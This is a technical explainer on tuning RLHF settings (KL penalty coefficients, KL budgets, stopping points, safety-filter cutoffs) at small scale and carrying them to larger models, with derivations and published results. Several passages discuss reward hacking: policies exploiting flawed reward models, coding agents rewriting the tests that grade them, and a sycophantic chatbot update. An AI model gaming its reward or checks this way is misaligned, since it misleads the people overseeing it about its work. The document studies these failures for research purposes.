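# Alignment hyperparameters and safety thresholds tuned at one model scale

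## What is tuned on small models before a large one is trained

Alignment hyperparameters are numbers that developers set by hand when they train a language model to behave as people want. Training adjusts the model's internal weights automatically, but developers decide beforehand how strongly to hold the model near its starting point and when to stop. Another such number, used after training, is the score at which a safety filter blocks a request. Developers usually find these values by trial on small models and then use them on a larger one without retuning, a practice known as hyperparameter transfer. Whether a value is still right for the larger model depends on what the number does.

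### From comparisons to a reward

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and generates one by sampling from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy. A newly pretrained policy imitates internet text, which is often unlike the answer a person asking a question wants.

The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate good responses that hired labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference policy, from which the policy's later drift is measured. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000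 prompts. Each ranking yields between six and 36 pairs, and each pair records which response a person preferred. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of text.

Training fits a reward model's scores so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a gap of two points to 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

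In the last step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. Labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A reward model is also useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger n optimizes harder against the reward model but requires more sampling.

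### How far a policy has moved

Both methods shift the distribution of responses away from the reference policy. The standard measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of response y under the policy, q(y) is its probability under the reference policy, and the sum is over all responses. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

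Suppose that only two responses exist, a short answer and a long one, and that the reference policy gives each half the time. If training moves the policy to 90% long and 10% short, its KL divergence from the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the reference policy had instead given the long answer only 10% of the time, the same trained policy would have a KL divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76 nats. The divergence is nearly five times as large for the same final behavior because the second reference policy gave the long answer less often.

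For best-of-n, the KL divergence can be calculated from n alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a formula from earlier work on summarization, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. They found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for comparable optimization, so a figure in nats from one method can't be applied to the other. Reinforcement learning researchers often plot results against the square root of the KL divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that reward-model scores rise almost linearly with this square root.

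Most RLHF recipes penalize the policy for drifting from the model it started as. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) subtracts β ln [p(y)/q(y)] from the score of each response y, where β is the KL coefficient and p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of y under the policy and the starting model. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which the scores are somewhat reliable.

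### Proxy reward and true reward

That second reason reflects the method's main weakness. Developers want to increase the true reward, the actual quality of a response, but they optimize a proxy reward, the score from the reward model. The two differ for several reasons.

Reward models are imperfect partly because people disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted those of others with about 70% accuracy. They also reduce many qualities to a single number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as lossy compression, since a flawed reward model can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. A reward model can also be much smaller than the policy it scores. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward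 models for policies of every size, up to 175 billion, partly to save compute and partly because training a reward model at 175 billion could be unstable.

In RLHF, optimizing against an imperfect proxy reward helps at first, but past some point the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is called overoptimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." To observe it without paying for large numbers of human judgments, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As they optimized against the proxies, the score from the gold model rose, peaked and then declined.

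Random error alone cannot produce that decline, at least if the error is well behaved. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. If a response's proxy reward is two points above average, its true reward is, on average, one point above average, and noise accounts for the other point. The expected true reward therefore rises half as fast as the proxy reward, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

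Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh ones. Lambert points out in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that an overoptimized policy does improve at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy itself is flawed. This makes the problem hard to see during training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. By Lambert's account, a reward built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in comparison tests preferred the new version. Some expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

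### Why the tuning happens on small models

A full-size training run is too expensive to repeat just to compare settings. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Companies therefore compare settings in smaller runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest includes experiments at various scales, but also synthetic data and models that were never released.

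Alignment training comes after pretraining, so two KL coefficients can be compared on the same pretrained model, but each alignment run can still take a lot of compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for its pretraining. In a pretraining study, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) had to try 256 combinations of settings at each model size to obtain an accurate trend. Trying that many combinations in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning would take almost ten times as much compute as pretraining the model did, whereas the smallest models of Lourie and colleagues, with 4 million parameters, train in under an hour on one GPU.

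Some researchers skip the hyperparameter search. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) used the same training settings, including a KL target of 6 nats, for models from 70 million to 410 million parameters, and adjusted only the size of the trainable add-on to each model.

The settings are of three kinds, which take effect at different times. A coefficient, such as β, is a weight in the training objective. It applies at every step and determines how much proxy reward is needed to offset a nat of drift. Khatri and colleagues effectively set it to zero by leaving out the KL penalty, in line with other reports on large-scale training for reasoning.

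A stopping point limits the amount of optimization. Developers can express it as a number of training steps, a KL budget K for the policy, or the n in best-of-n. A KL penalty coefficient can serve the same purpose. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early would.

Setting a refusal cutoff doesn't require training the policy. Many chat services run a separate classifier over prompts and responses; Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, names WildGuard and Llama Guard as examples. If the classifier outputs a score, the service blocks anything that scores above the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff blocks more harmful requests but also turns away more harmless users, so the right value depends on how the classifier's scores are distributed and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

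### Three ways a borrowed setting can fail

In the mildest failure, the best value changes smoothly with scale. A recent result on KL budgets illustrates this, though it concerns the amount of preference data rather than model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min{ln M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. A budget far below ln M leaves information in the comparisons unused, and one far above it invites overoptimization. Taken literally, the formula implies that ten times as many comparisons support a budget larger by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. It closely fit the paper's experiments, which used proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. A developer who reuses an old budget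 with a larger dataset will be somewhat off, but a few intermediate runs can show the direction and size of the error.

The same number can also have a different effect on the new model. The KL coefficient β weighs reward against divergence from the reference policy, measured in nats, and the scale of the reward is partly an accident of training. If one reward model spreads its scores twice as widely as another, β = 0.1 restrains the policy half as much. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) dealt with this by rescaling rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference policy's responses. Cutoffs have the same problem, since a score of 0.8 from one classifier may indicate a much riskier request than 0.8 from its successor. These numbers need to be converted to a common scale, and plotting a trend in the raw values could mislead.

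In the worst case, no value of a hyperparameter or threshold works at the larger scale. Gao and colleagues warn that their trends may break down once policies can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the models in their experiments could not do. Wang and colleagues list forms this could take, including coding agents that rewrite the tests used to grade them, and argue that such exploits grow more serious with capability. Tightening the KL budget may not help because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behavior substantially within a small budget. If cheating is the easiest way to get a high score, true reward may fall from the first steps of training, in which case the best budget is zero. Similarly, no cutoff works if a classifier gives harmful and harmless requests the same scores.

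Pretraining results give some grounds for optimism. Lourie and colleagues found that larger models are less sensitive to their settings. The share of randomly chosen combinations of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. But Khatri and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, some methods that look better at small compute turn out worse at large compute. Pretraining is also the easier case because the developer's goal is lower prediction error, which is what training optimizes. In RLHF, a larger model that optimizes more smoothly may only exploit the flaws in its reward model more easily.

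A setting can pass every safety test on weaker models and still be unsafe for a stronger one. Suppose a team finds that a budget of 10 nats keeps a small coding model from cheating. If that model could not have rewritten its tests anyway, 50 nats might have been just as safe, and the team has learned almost nothing about a model that can rewrite them. The stronger model's proxy reward will look excellent whether or not it cheats. If capability grows gradually, cheating may appear at an intermediate size, while the stakes are still low, but after a sudden gain the full-size model may be the first to cheat.

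## The KL penalty coefficient and why one value acts differently across models

The KL penalty lowers the reward by β for each nat the policy diverges from the starting model, so at β = 0.1, a divergence of 10 nats lowers the reward by one point. How far the policy diverges during training depends on how much reward it gains per nat, which varies with the reward model, the starting model and the length of the responses. A value of β tuned on a small model can therefore constrain a large one much more or much less than its developers intended.

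### The best policy for a given β

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the proxy reward of response y, with p(y) and q(y) defined as before. The developer wants the policy that maximizes expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence:

J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to mid-2000s control theory and cites *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* as one of the papers that brought it to language models.

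The solution takes only a few lines of algebra, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. Dividing J by −β turns the problem into minimizing

Σ p(y) { ln [p(y) / q(y)] − r(y)/β }

Now define a new distribution,

p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ q(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting p\* into the expression above leaves KL(p‖p\*) − ln Z. The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore p\* itself.

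The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. If one response outscores another by β points, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a short and a long answer equally often. If the long answer scores one point higher, β = 0.455 produces the 90/10 split, with a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. If the reference policy had given the long answer only 10% of the time, the same rewards and β would raise it to 50%, with a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. Two starting models can thus respond differently to the same β even when a reward model scores their responses identically.

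In this formula, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels in Z. Responses with equal scores also keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, but only when β > 0. At β = 0 the objective doesn't include the reference policy, so every policy that produces only top-scoring responses is optimal, including one that always gives the same answer.

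### From β to nats

To turn β into an amount of drift, suppose that the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the normal density by exp(r/β) gives the exponent

−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + r/β = −(r − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + constant

The right-hand side describes another normal curve of the same width, with its mean shifted up by σ²/β. Two normal curves of width σ whose means differ by m have a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²). The reweighting depends on a response only through its score, so the divergence between the two score distributions is also the divergence between the two policies. Setting m = σ²/β gives

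mean gain = σ²/β and KL = σ²/(2β²)

| σ under the reference policy | β | KL spent (nats) | Mean gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 2 | 1.4 |

A developer who carries β = 0.5 from a model with σ = 1 to one with σ = 0.7 unintentionally cuts the KL budget from 2 nats to about 1. Restoring the original budget requires β = 0.35, and in general a budget of K nats requires β = σ/√(2K). The two formulas also imply a gain of σ√(2 KL), which would explain why reward rises almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence in practice.

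σ is likely to change with scale. Since score differences are log odds, a reward model that can pick the better answer in a typical pair with only 60% confidence should score the two answers 0.41 points apart, and one that can do so with 80% confidence should score them 1.39 points apart. If σ grows in the same proportion, the better reward model makes the same β almost 12 times as permissive. A larger policy may lower σ, since answers that are all fairly good differ less in quality. If a developer scales up both models together, σ could rise or fall.

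Rewards for checkable problems, which are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, aren't close to normally distributed, but the reweighting formula still applies. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 solves it 99.5% of the time, with a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats from the reference. If a stronger reference policy already solves the problem half the time, the optimal policy solves it almost every time with a divergence of only 0.69 nats. With this kind of reward, more capable models should diverge less from their reference policies at the same β, and lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 should make almost no difference to final accuracy.

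This analysis assumes that training runs until reward and penalty balance, but actual runs often stop earlier. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* compared trained policies of 124 million parameters with an estimate of the true optimum, using a reward function that was known exactly. A significant gap remained after 2 million sampled continuations, but longer training largely closed it. When β is small, the formula for normally distributed rewards gives unrealistic results. With σ = 1 and β = 0.01, it gives 5,000 nats, which the policy could reach only if there were always rarer responses with higher rewards. When β is this small, the learning rate and the number of steps probably control the drift more than β does. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty acts much like stopping early.

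### Normalization, length and code

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* normalized the scores to a variance of 1, which addresses a changing σ, but that variance is taken over all prompts together and so includes differences between prompts. For example, every answer to an easy question may outscore every answer to a hard one. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the optimum, so only the spread within each prompt matters. If half the variance lies between prompts, the within-prompt σ is 0.71, and the optimum at β = 0.5 has a KL divergence of 1 nat instead of 2.

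Normalization also discards useful information about how well the reward model distinguishes between responses. On the original log-odds scale, a reward model that barely distinguishes between them has a small σ, which automatically keeps the policy near its starting point. After rescaling, the policy drifts just as far with a poor reward model as with a good one.

Researchers differ on whether to rescale reward scores. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, converted their reward models' scores back to log odds and standardized them, partly to balance them against the KL penalty. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, left the scores as they were and found training "quite robust" to differences in range. They did standardize the advantages (estimates of how much better than expected each token turned out) in each batch, which keeps the size of the training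 steps similar whatever the scale of the scores. If a run also ends well before reward and penalty balance, the scale may have little visible effect, which could explain why their finding seems to contradict the formula.

The effect of β also depends on response length. In the usual implementation, which Ivison and colleagues describe, each token receives its own penalty of β ln(p/q), and the reward model's score arrives at the last token. The per-token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response, so applying them separately changes the timing but not the total, which grows with length. Suppose a policy drifts by an average of 0.01 nats per token. The total drift is then 1 nat for a 100-token answer and 100 nats for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. At β = 0.001 the penalties are 0.001 and 0.1 points, and the second is a substantial deduction when a correct answer earns 1. A fixed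 β therefore constrains a model more tightly as it learns to reason at greater length. Penalizing the average drift per token would remove this effect, but β would then be in different units and its old value would no longer apply.

Even with the same model, data and length, β can act differently in different code because there are two common ways to estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Let u be the probability of a sampled token under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The k1 estimate is ln u, and the k3 estimate is 1/u + ln u − 1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) attributes k1 to InstructGPT and k3 to DeepSeekMath, which used it in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a token that the policy has made twice as likely, k1 gives 0.69 nats and k3 gives 0.19. For one it has made half as likely, k1 gives −0.69 and k3 gives 0.31. Over many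 samples, both average out to the KL divergence.

PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the training loss and differentiates it directly. Differentiating the k3 estimator this way gives, on average, the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(q‖p). *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared these methods by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems for 150 steps with β = 0.1 throughout. Subtracting k1 from the reward worked best on problems like those in training. Adding k3 to the loss did worse than every version with a correct gradient.

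GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the KL penalty is a term in the loss, this division rescales the reward but not the penalty, so the effective coefficient on the original reward scale is β times that standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a problem the policy solves half the time and 0.1 for one it solves 1% of the time, which makes the penalty five times weaker on the harder problem. The effective coefficient also changes as the policy improves.

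### Fixing the divergence and letting β vary

Since σ is hard to know in advance, a developer can choose the divergence and let software find the β that produces it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up with quite different KL divergences. For a target of K nats, the controller first computes the relative error

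e = (KL − K)/K, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

and then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. A policy that has drifted too far faces a higher price, but the price rises by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes 35 updates. The researchers set targets of 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. For summaries they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

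If the scores are normal and training runs long enough, such a controller settles at β = σ/√(2K) without anyone measuring σ. Models with the same K therefore drift by comparable amounts, as in the experiments on 70- to 410-million-parameter models that shared a 6-nat target. The controller can't determine whether the same K suits every model.

Adaptive control is still in use. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models with a coarser version that multiplies β by 1.5 when the measured KL is more than 20% above its target of 0.03 and divides β by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% below. If the target is a per-token average, a 500-token response at that target would be about 15 nats from the reference policy, so the target is less strict than it looks next to those from 2019. The recipe also keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15. If a model needed a value outside this range, β would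 stay at one of the limits and act like a fixed coefficient.

An adaptive controller can also overcorrect. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) ran PPO with adaptive control from an initial β of 0.05, and the reward began to fall partway through training. The policy had moved so far from its starting point that the growing penalty outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but with a much larger divergence. Ivison and colleagues used a fixed coefficient and noted that most of the recent implementations no longer used adaptive control.

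### Published values at different model sizes

Meta changed β with model size when training its Llama 2 chat models. Touvron and colleagues used 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. In their account of PPO training, they give no reason for the change and report no sweep of alternatives. They say that the penalty stabilizes training and reduces reward hacking, but that would apply at any size.

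Two values of β across four model sizes, chosen for unstated reasons, aren't enough to show that larger models need a weaker penalty. With standardized scores, the formula for normally distributed scores gives 5,000 nats for the smaller models and 20,000 for the larger ones, and neither is realistic for runs of 200 to 400 iterations. The researchers also used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so the stopping rule may have limited the drift more than β did. The models also differed in more than size, because before PPO the researchers fine-tuned the smaller ones on the best of many responses sampled from the 70-billion-parameter model.

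In the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, the chosen β did not fall with model size. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes training with rewards for verifiably correct answers, using β values of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1. It marks 0.07 as the final value at 7 billion parameters and 0.1 at 13 billion, although a settings table in the same report lists 0.05 for the smaller model. The 32-billion-parameter model also used 0.1, but with GRPO. Because 0.1 was the highest value tried for the 13-billion-parameter model, the optimum could be higher. The model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B* lists 0.07 for a model ten times the size of the smallest OLMo here, trained with a similar recipe but from a different base.

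Ivison and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared β values of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05. However, they varied the size of the reward model and kept the policy at 13 billion parameters. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank, and they used 0.05. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, performance was less sensitive to lower values, and they used 0.0325. They take this as a sign that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize against. If σ was the same for both, the lower coefficient allows about 2.4 times as much KL divergence.

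The reward scores weren't normalized, so the smaller β might only reflect a difference in scale. If the larger reward model's scores had a 35% smaller spread, a 35% smaller β would keep the same balance between reward and KL penalty. But rescaling the scores would change which β works best without raising the best achievable performance. With the larger reward model, trained on the same data as the smaller one, average performance rose from 62.2 to 62.8 and accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 53% to 58%. The average gain is small, but together the two results suggest that the larger reward model was better and could support more optimization.

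The best β in these experiments also depended on the test. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, the lowest β shown did best, even as mathematics scores dropped. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing harder against them produced responses GPT-4 preferred. A developer who tunes β on a test that resembles the proxy reward will tend to set it too low.

The most direct comparison across policy sizes comes from Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. With normalized rewards and β = 0.05 at every size, training remained stable, and the largest model's KL divergence stayed small. They also tried replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's output. With the bonus, the KL divergence of the 1- and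 6.9-billion-parameter models could grow steadily without an immediate collapse. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar divergences, and none of the six bonus sizes they tried prevented this. They conclude that the safe amount of KL divergence depends on the model.

It is hard to conclude more than that, because the middle size did worst, which no simple scaling rule would predict, and each configuration ran with a single seed. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that chance might explain the pattern. This is a serious possibility, given the large differences between seeds that led to adaptive control in 2019. They also held β fixed in the KL-penalized runs, so those runs don't show whether its best value changes with policy size.

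### Recipes with a weak penalty or none

Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026. When the reward comes from checking answers, many developers leave it out. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the recipes without one. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported substantial improvements. So training can work with or without the penalty, but these results don't show which coefficient is best.

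Some groups have measured the effect of removing it, mostly on mathematics:

- *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes runs with several coefficients on a 7-billion-parameter model. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence from the reference policy was close to zero, and the survey notes that scores on a mathematics competition then leveled off.
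- *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) compared no penalty, a fixed β of 0.001 and a coefficient that decayed from 0.001 to zero. The fixed value guarded against degradation early on but limited improvement later.
- In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty raised average scores by 2.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The two came from different model families, so the gap between them isn't a clean effect of size.
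- *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found differences of less than a point. Removing the penalty raised the average from 53.4 to 54.0 with ordinary GRPO, but lowered it from 54.1 to 53.3 with the paper's own reward.

The reweighting formula alone does not easily explain these results. Moving from 1% to near-certain success requires about 4.6 nats, which at β = 0.001 incurs a penalty of less than 0.005 points. For so small a coefficient to limit a model's improvement, the policy must be drifting much further than the task requires, which could easily happen over thousands of tokens of reasoning. The flawed gradient of k3 in the loss may also contribute.

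Removing the penalty is riskier outside mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained models to assign billing codes to hospital stays, and runs without a penalty frequently collapsed. Those that finished did better than the standard recipe, but this comparison overstates the method's performance because it excludes the collapsed runs. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that, without a KL term, GRPO's error rose during training when rewards were sparse and came only at the end. However, its penalty measured drift from the recent policy that had generated the training data, not from a fixed reference policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. A coefficient tuned on a small model solving mathematics problems may therefore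 fail on a larger model doing a different task because of the change in task, regardless of any effect of size.

Papers compare training with and without a KL penalty more often than they search over several nonzero coefficients. *RLBFF* (2025) describes two such searches. For a reward model that writes out its judgments, 0.01 was the best of five values from 0.001 to 0.3, which makes it a measured optimum for that setup. In the later alignment of a policy, 0.01 also did better, but it was compared only with 0.05, so that result doesn't establish an optimum.

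Many other recent settings only show what is done in practice. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) set β to zero because earlier work had found the penalty harmful when the reward is exact. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) also used no penalty. *Euston* (2026) kept a coefficient of 0.001, which it described as low, for an 8-billion-parameter model and tested general capabilities after training because the policy had so much freedom to drift.

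*Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the KL penalty because the policy and reference policy did not fit together in the memory of two H100 chips. A reference policy normally takes up as much memory as the policy's own weights, so the pressure to drop the penalty grows with model size, regardless of which β would be safest.

Most of these comparisons also judge β by how well the model solves problems, which may be a poor guide to how drift affects its other behavior. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned models. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models both ended with β = 0.1, but over the final reinforcement learning stage the smaller model's safety score fell by 0.6 points and the larger one's by 6.0. Size may not be the cause, since the 1-billion-parameter model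 lost 2.3 points. Like the largest model, it was trained with GRPO instead of PPO. The 32-billion-parameter model's average score across all tests was 68.8 both before and after that stage, so a developer choosing β by the average would have missed the drop in safety.

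## When to stop optimizing against a reward model

Whether a developer limits drift through β or a KL budget, the best place to stop is where true reward peaks. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model, which made it practical to measure that peak many times, and fitted curves to the results. The curves show what the peak depends on and how much true reward is lost by stopping too early or too late.

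### A gold reward model in place of people

The experiment followed the InstructGPT procedure and used GPT-3 models throughout. The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It scored pairs of responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and the higher-scoring response always counted as preferred. The researchers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and used the other 10,000 to test how well each proxy predicted the gold model's preferences. They also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them because both did little better than chance and deviated from the trend.

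They then optimized against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score throughout. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

In one example from the paper, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a far higher proxy reward but a gold score of −0.34. But of 30,000, it was a response about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

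The gold model makes mistakes too. In an online discussion of the paper, its first author, posting as leogao, pointed out that the setup ignores any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, which may well be the larger problem. If the proxies share a flaw with the gold model, true reward could peak before the gold score does.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the average gold score. The fitted curves are

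best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Each method has its own a and b, and both values can vary with the reward model. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying several, but the best-of-n form, which they chose using results up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve must be wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes this, but the altered curve extrapolated substantially worse.

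The coefficient a describes the early improvement. In the reinforcement learning curve, it is the gold score at 1 nat, where ln d is zero. The proxy reward rises faster, roughly linearly in d. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference in slope to random errors in the reward model, because optimization favors some responses that scored well by luck. The coefficient b bends the curve downward, capturing the decline they attribute mainly to unfamiliar responses. When a reader objected that such effects don't separate neatly, leogao agreed that beyond simple random noise the division is "a bit blurry".

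The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so

d\* = a/(2b), with height R\* = a²/(2b) − a²/(4b) = a²/(4b)

(A plot caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b ln d − b, so

d\* = exp(a/b − 1), with height R\* = b·d\*

The height follows because a − b ln d equals b at the peak. Squaring d\* gives the best KL budget K, which is a²/(4b²) for best-of-n and exp(2a/b − 2) for reinforcement learning.

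The following numbers are illustrative, with a = 1 for both methods, and don't come from any experiment:

| Method | b | Best KL budget (nats) | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-n | 0.4 | 1.56 | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

A modest improvement in b raises the best-of-n budget from about 6 samples to 12 but almost triples the reinforcement learning budget, because a/b is in an exponent in the reinforcement learning formula. The reinforcement learning budget is therefore much more sensitive to the quality of the reward model.

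*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the usual formula for converting n to nats is only an upper bound. The bound is loose when the reference policy often gives the same response. If the top-scoring response comes up 10% of the time, best-of-n can move the policy at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

### What a misplaced stopping point costs

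Suppose a developer finds the 20.1-nat budget with a reward model for which b = 0.4, then reuses it with a worse one for which b = 0.5. The final gold score is 4.48 × (1 − 0.5 × 1.5), or 1.12, whereas stopping at 7.4 nats would have given 1.36. The opposite mistake, stopping at 7.4 nats when b = 0.4, yields 1.63 instead of 1.79.

If training stops at a distance d = c·d\*, where d\* is the best distance, the formulas imply that the policy keeps a share c(1 − ln c) of the peak gain in reinforcement learning and c(2 − c) in best-of-n, whatever the values of a and b.

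| KL spent, relative to the best budget | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

Small errors in the optimization budget reduce the average gold score only slightly, and undershooting reduces it less than overshooting by the same factor. A developer who is unsure of the budget should therefore stop early. This rule is based only on the average gold score, though, which can be high even when a few responses are very bad.

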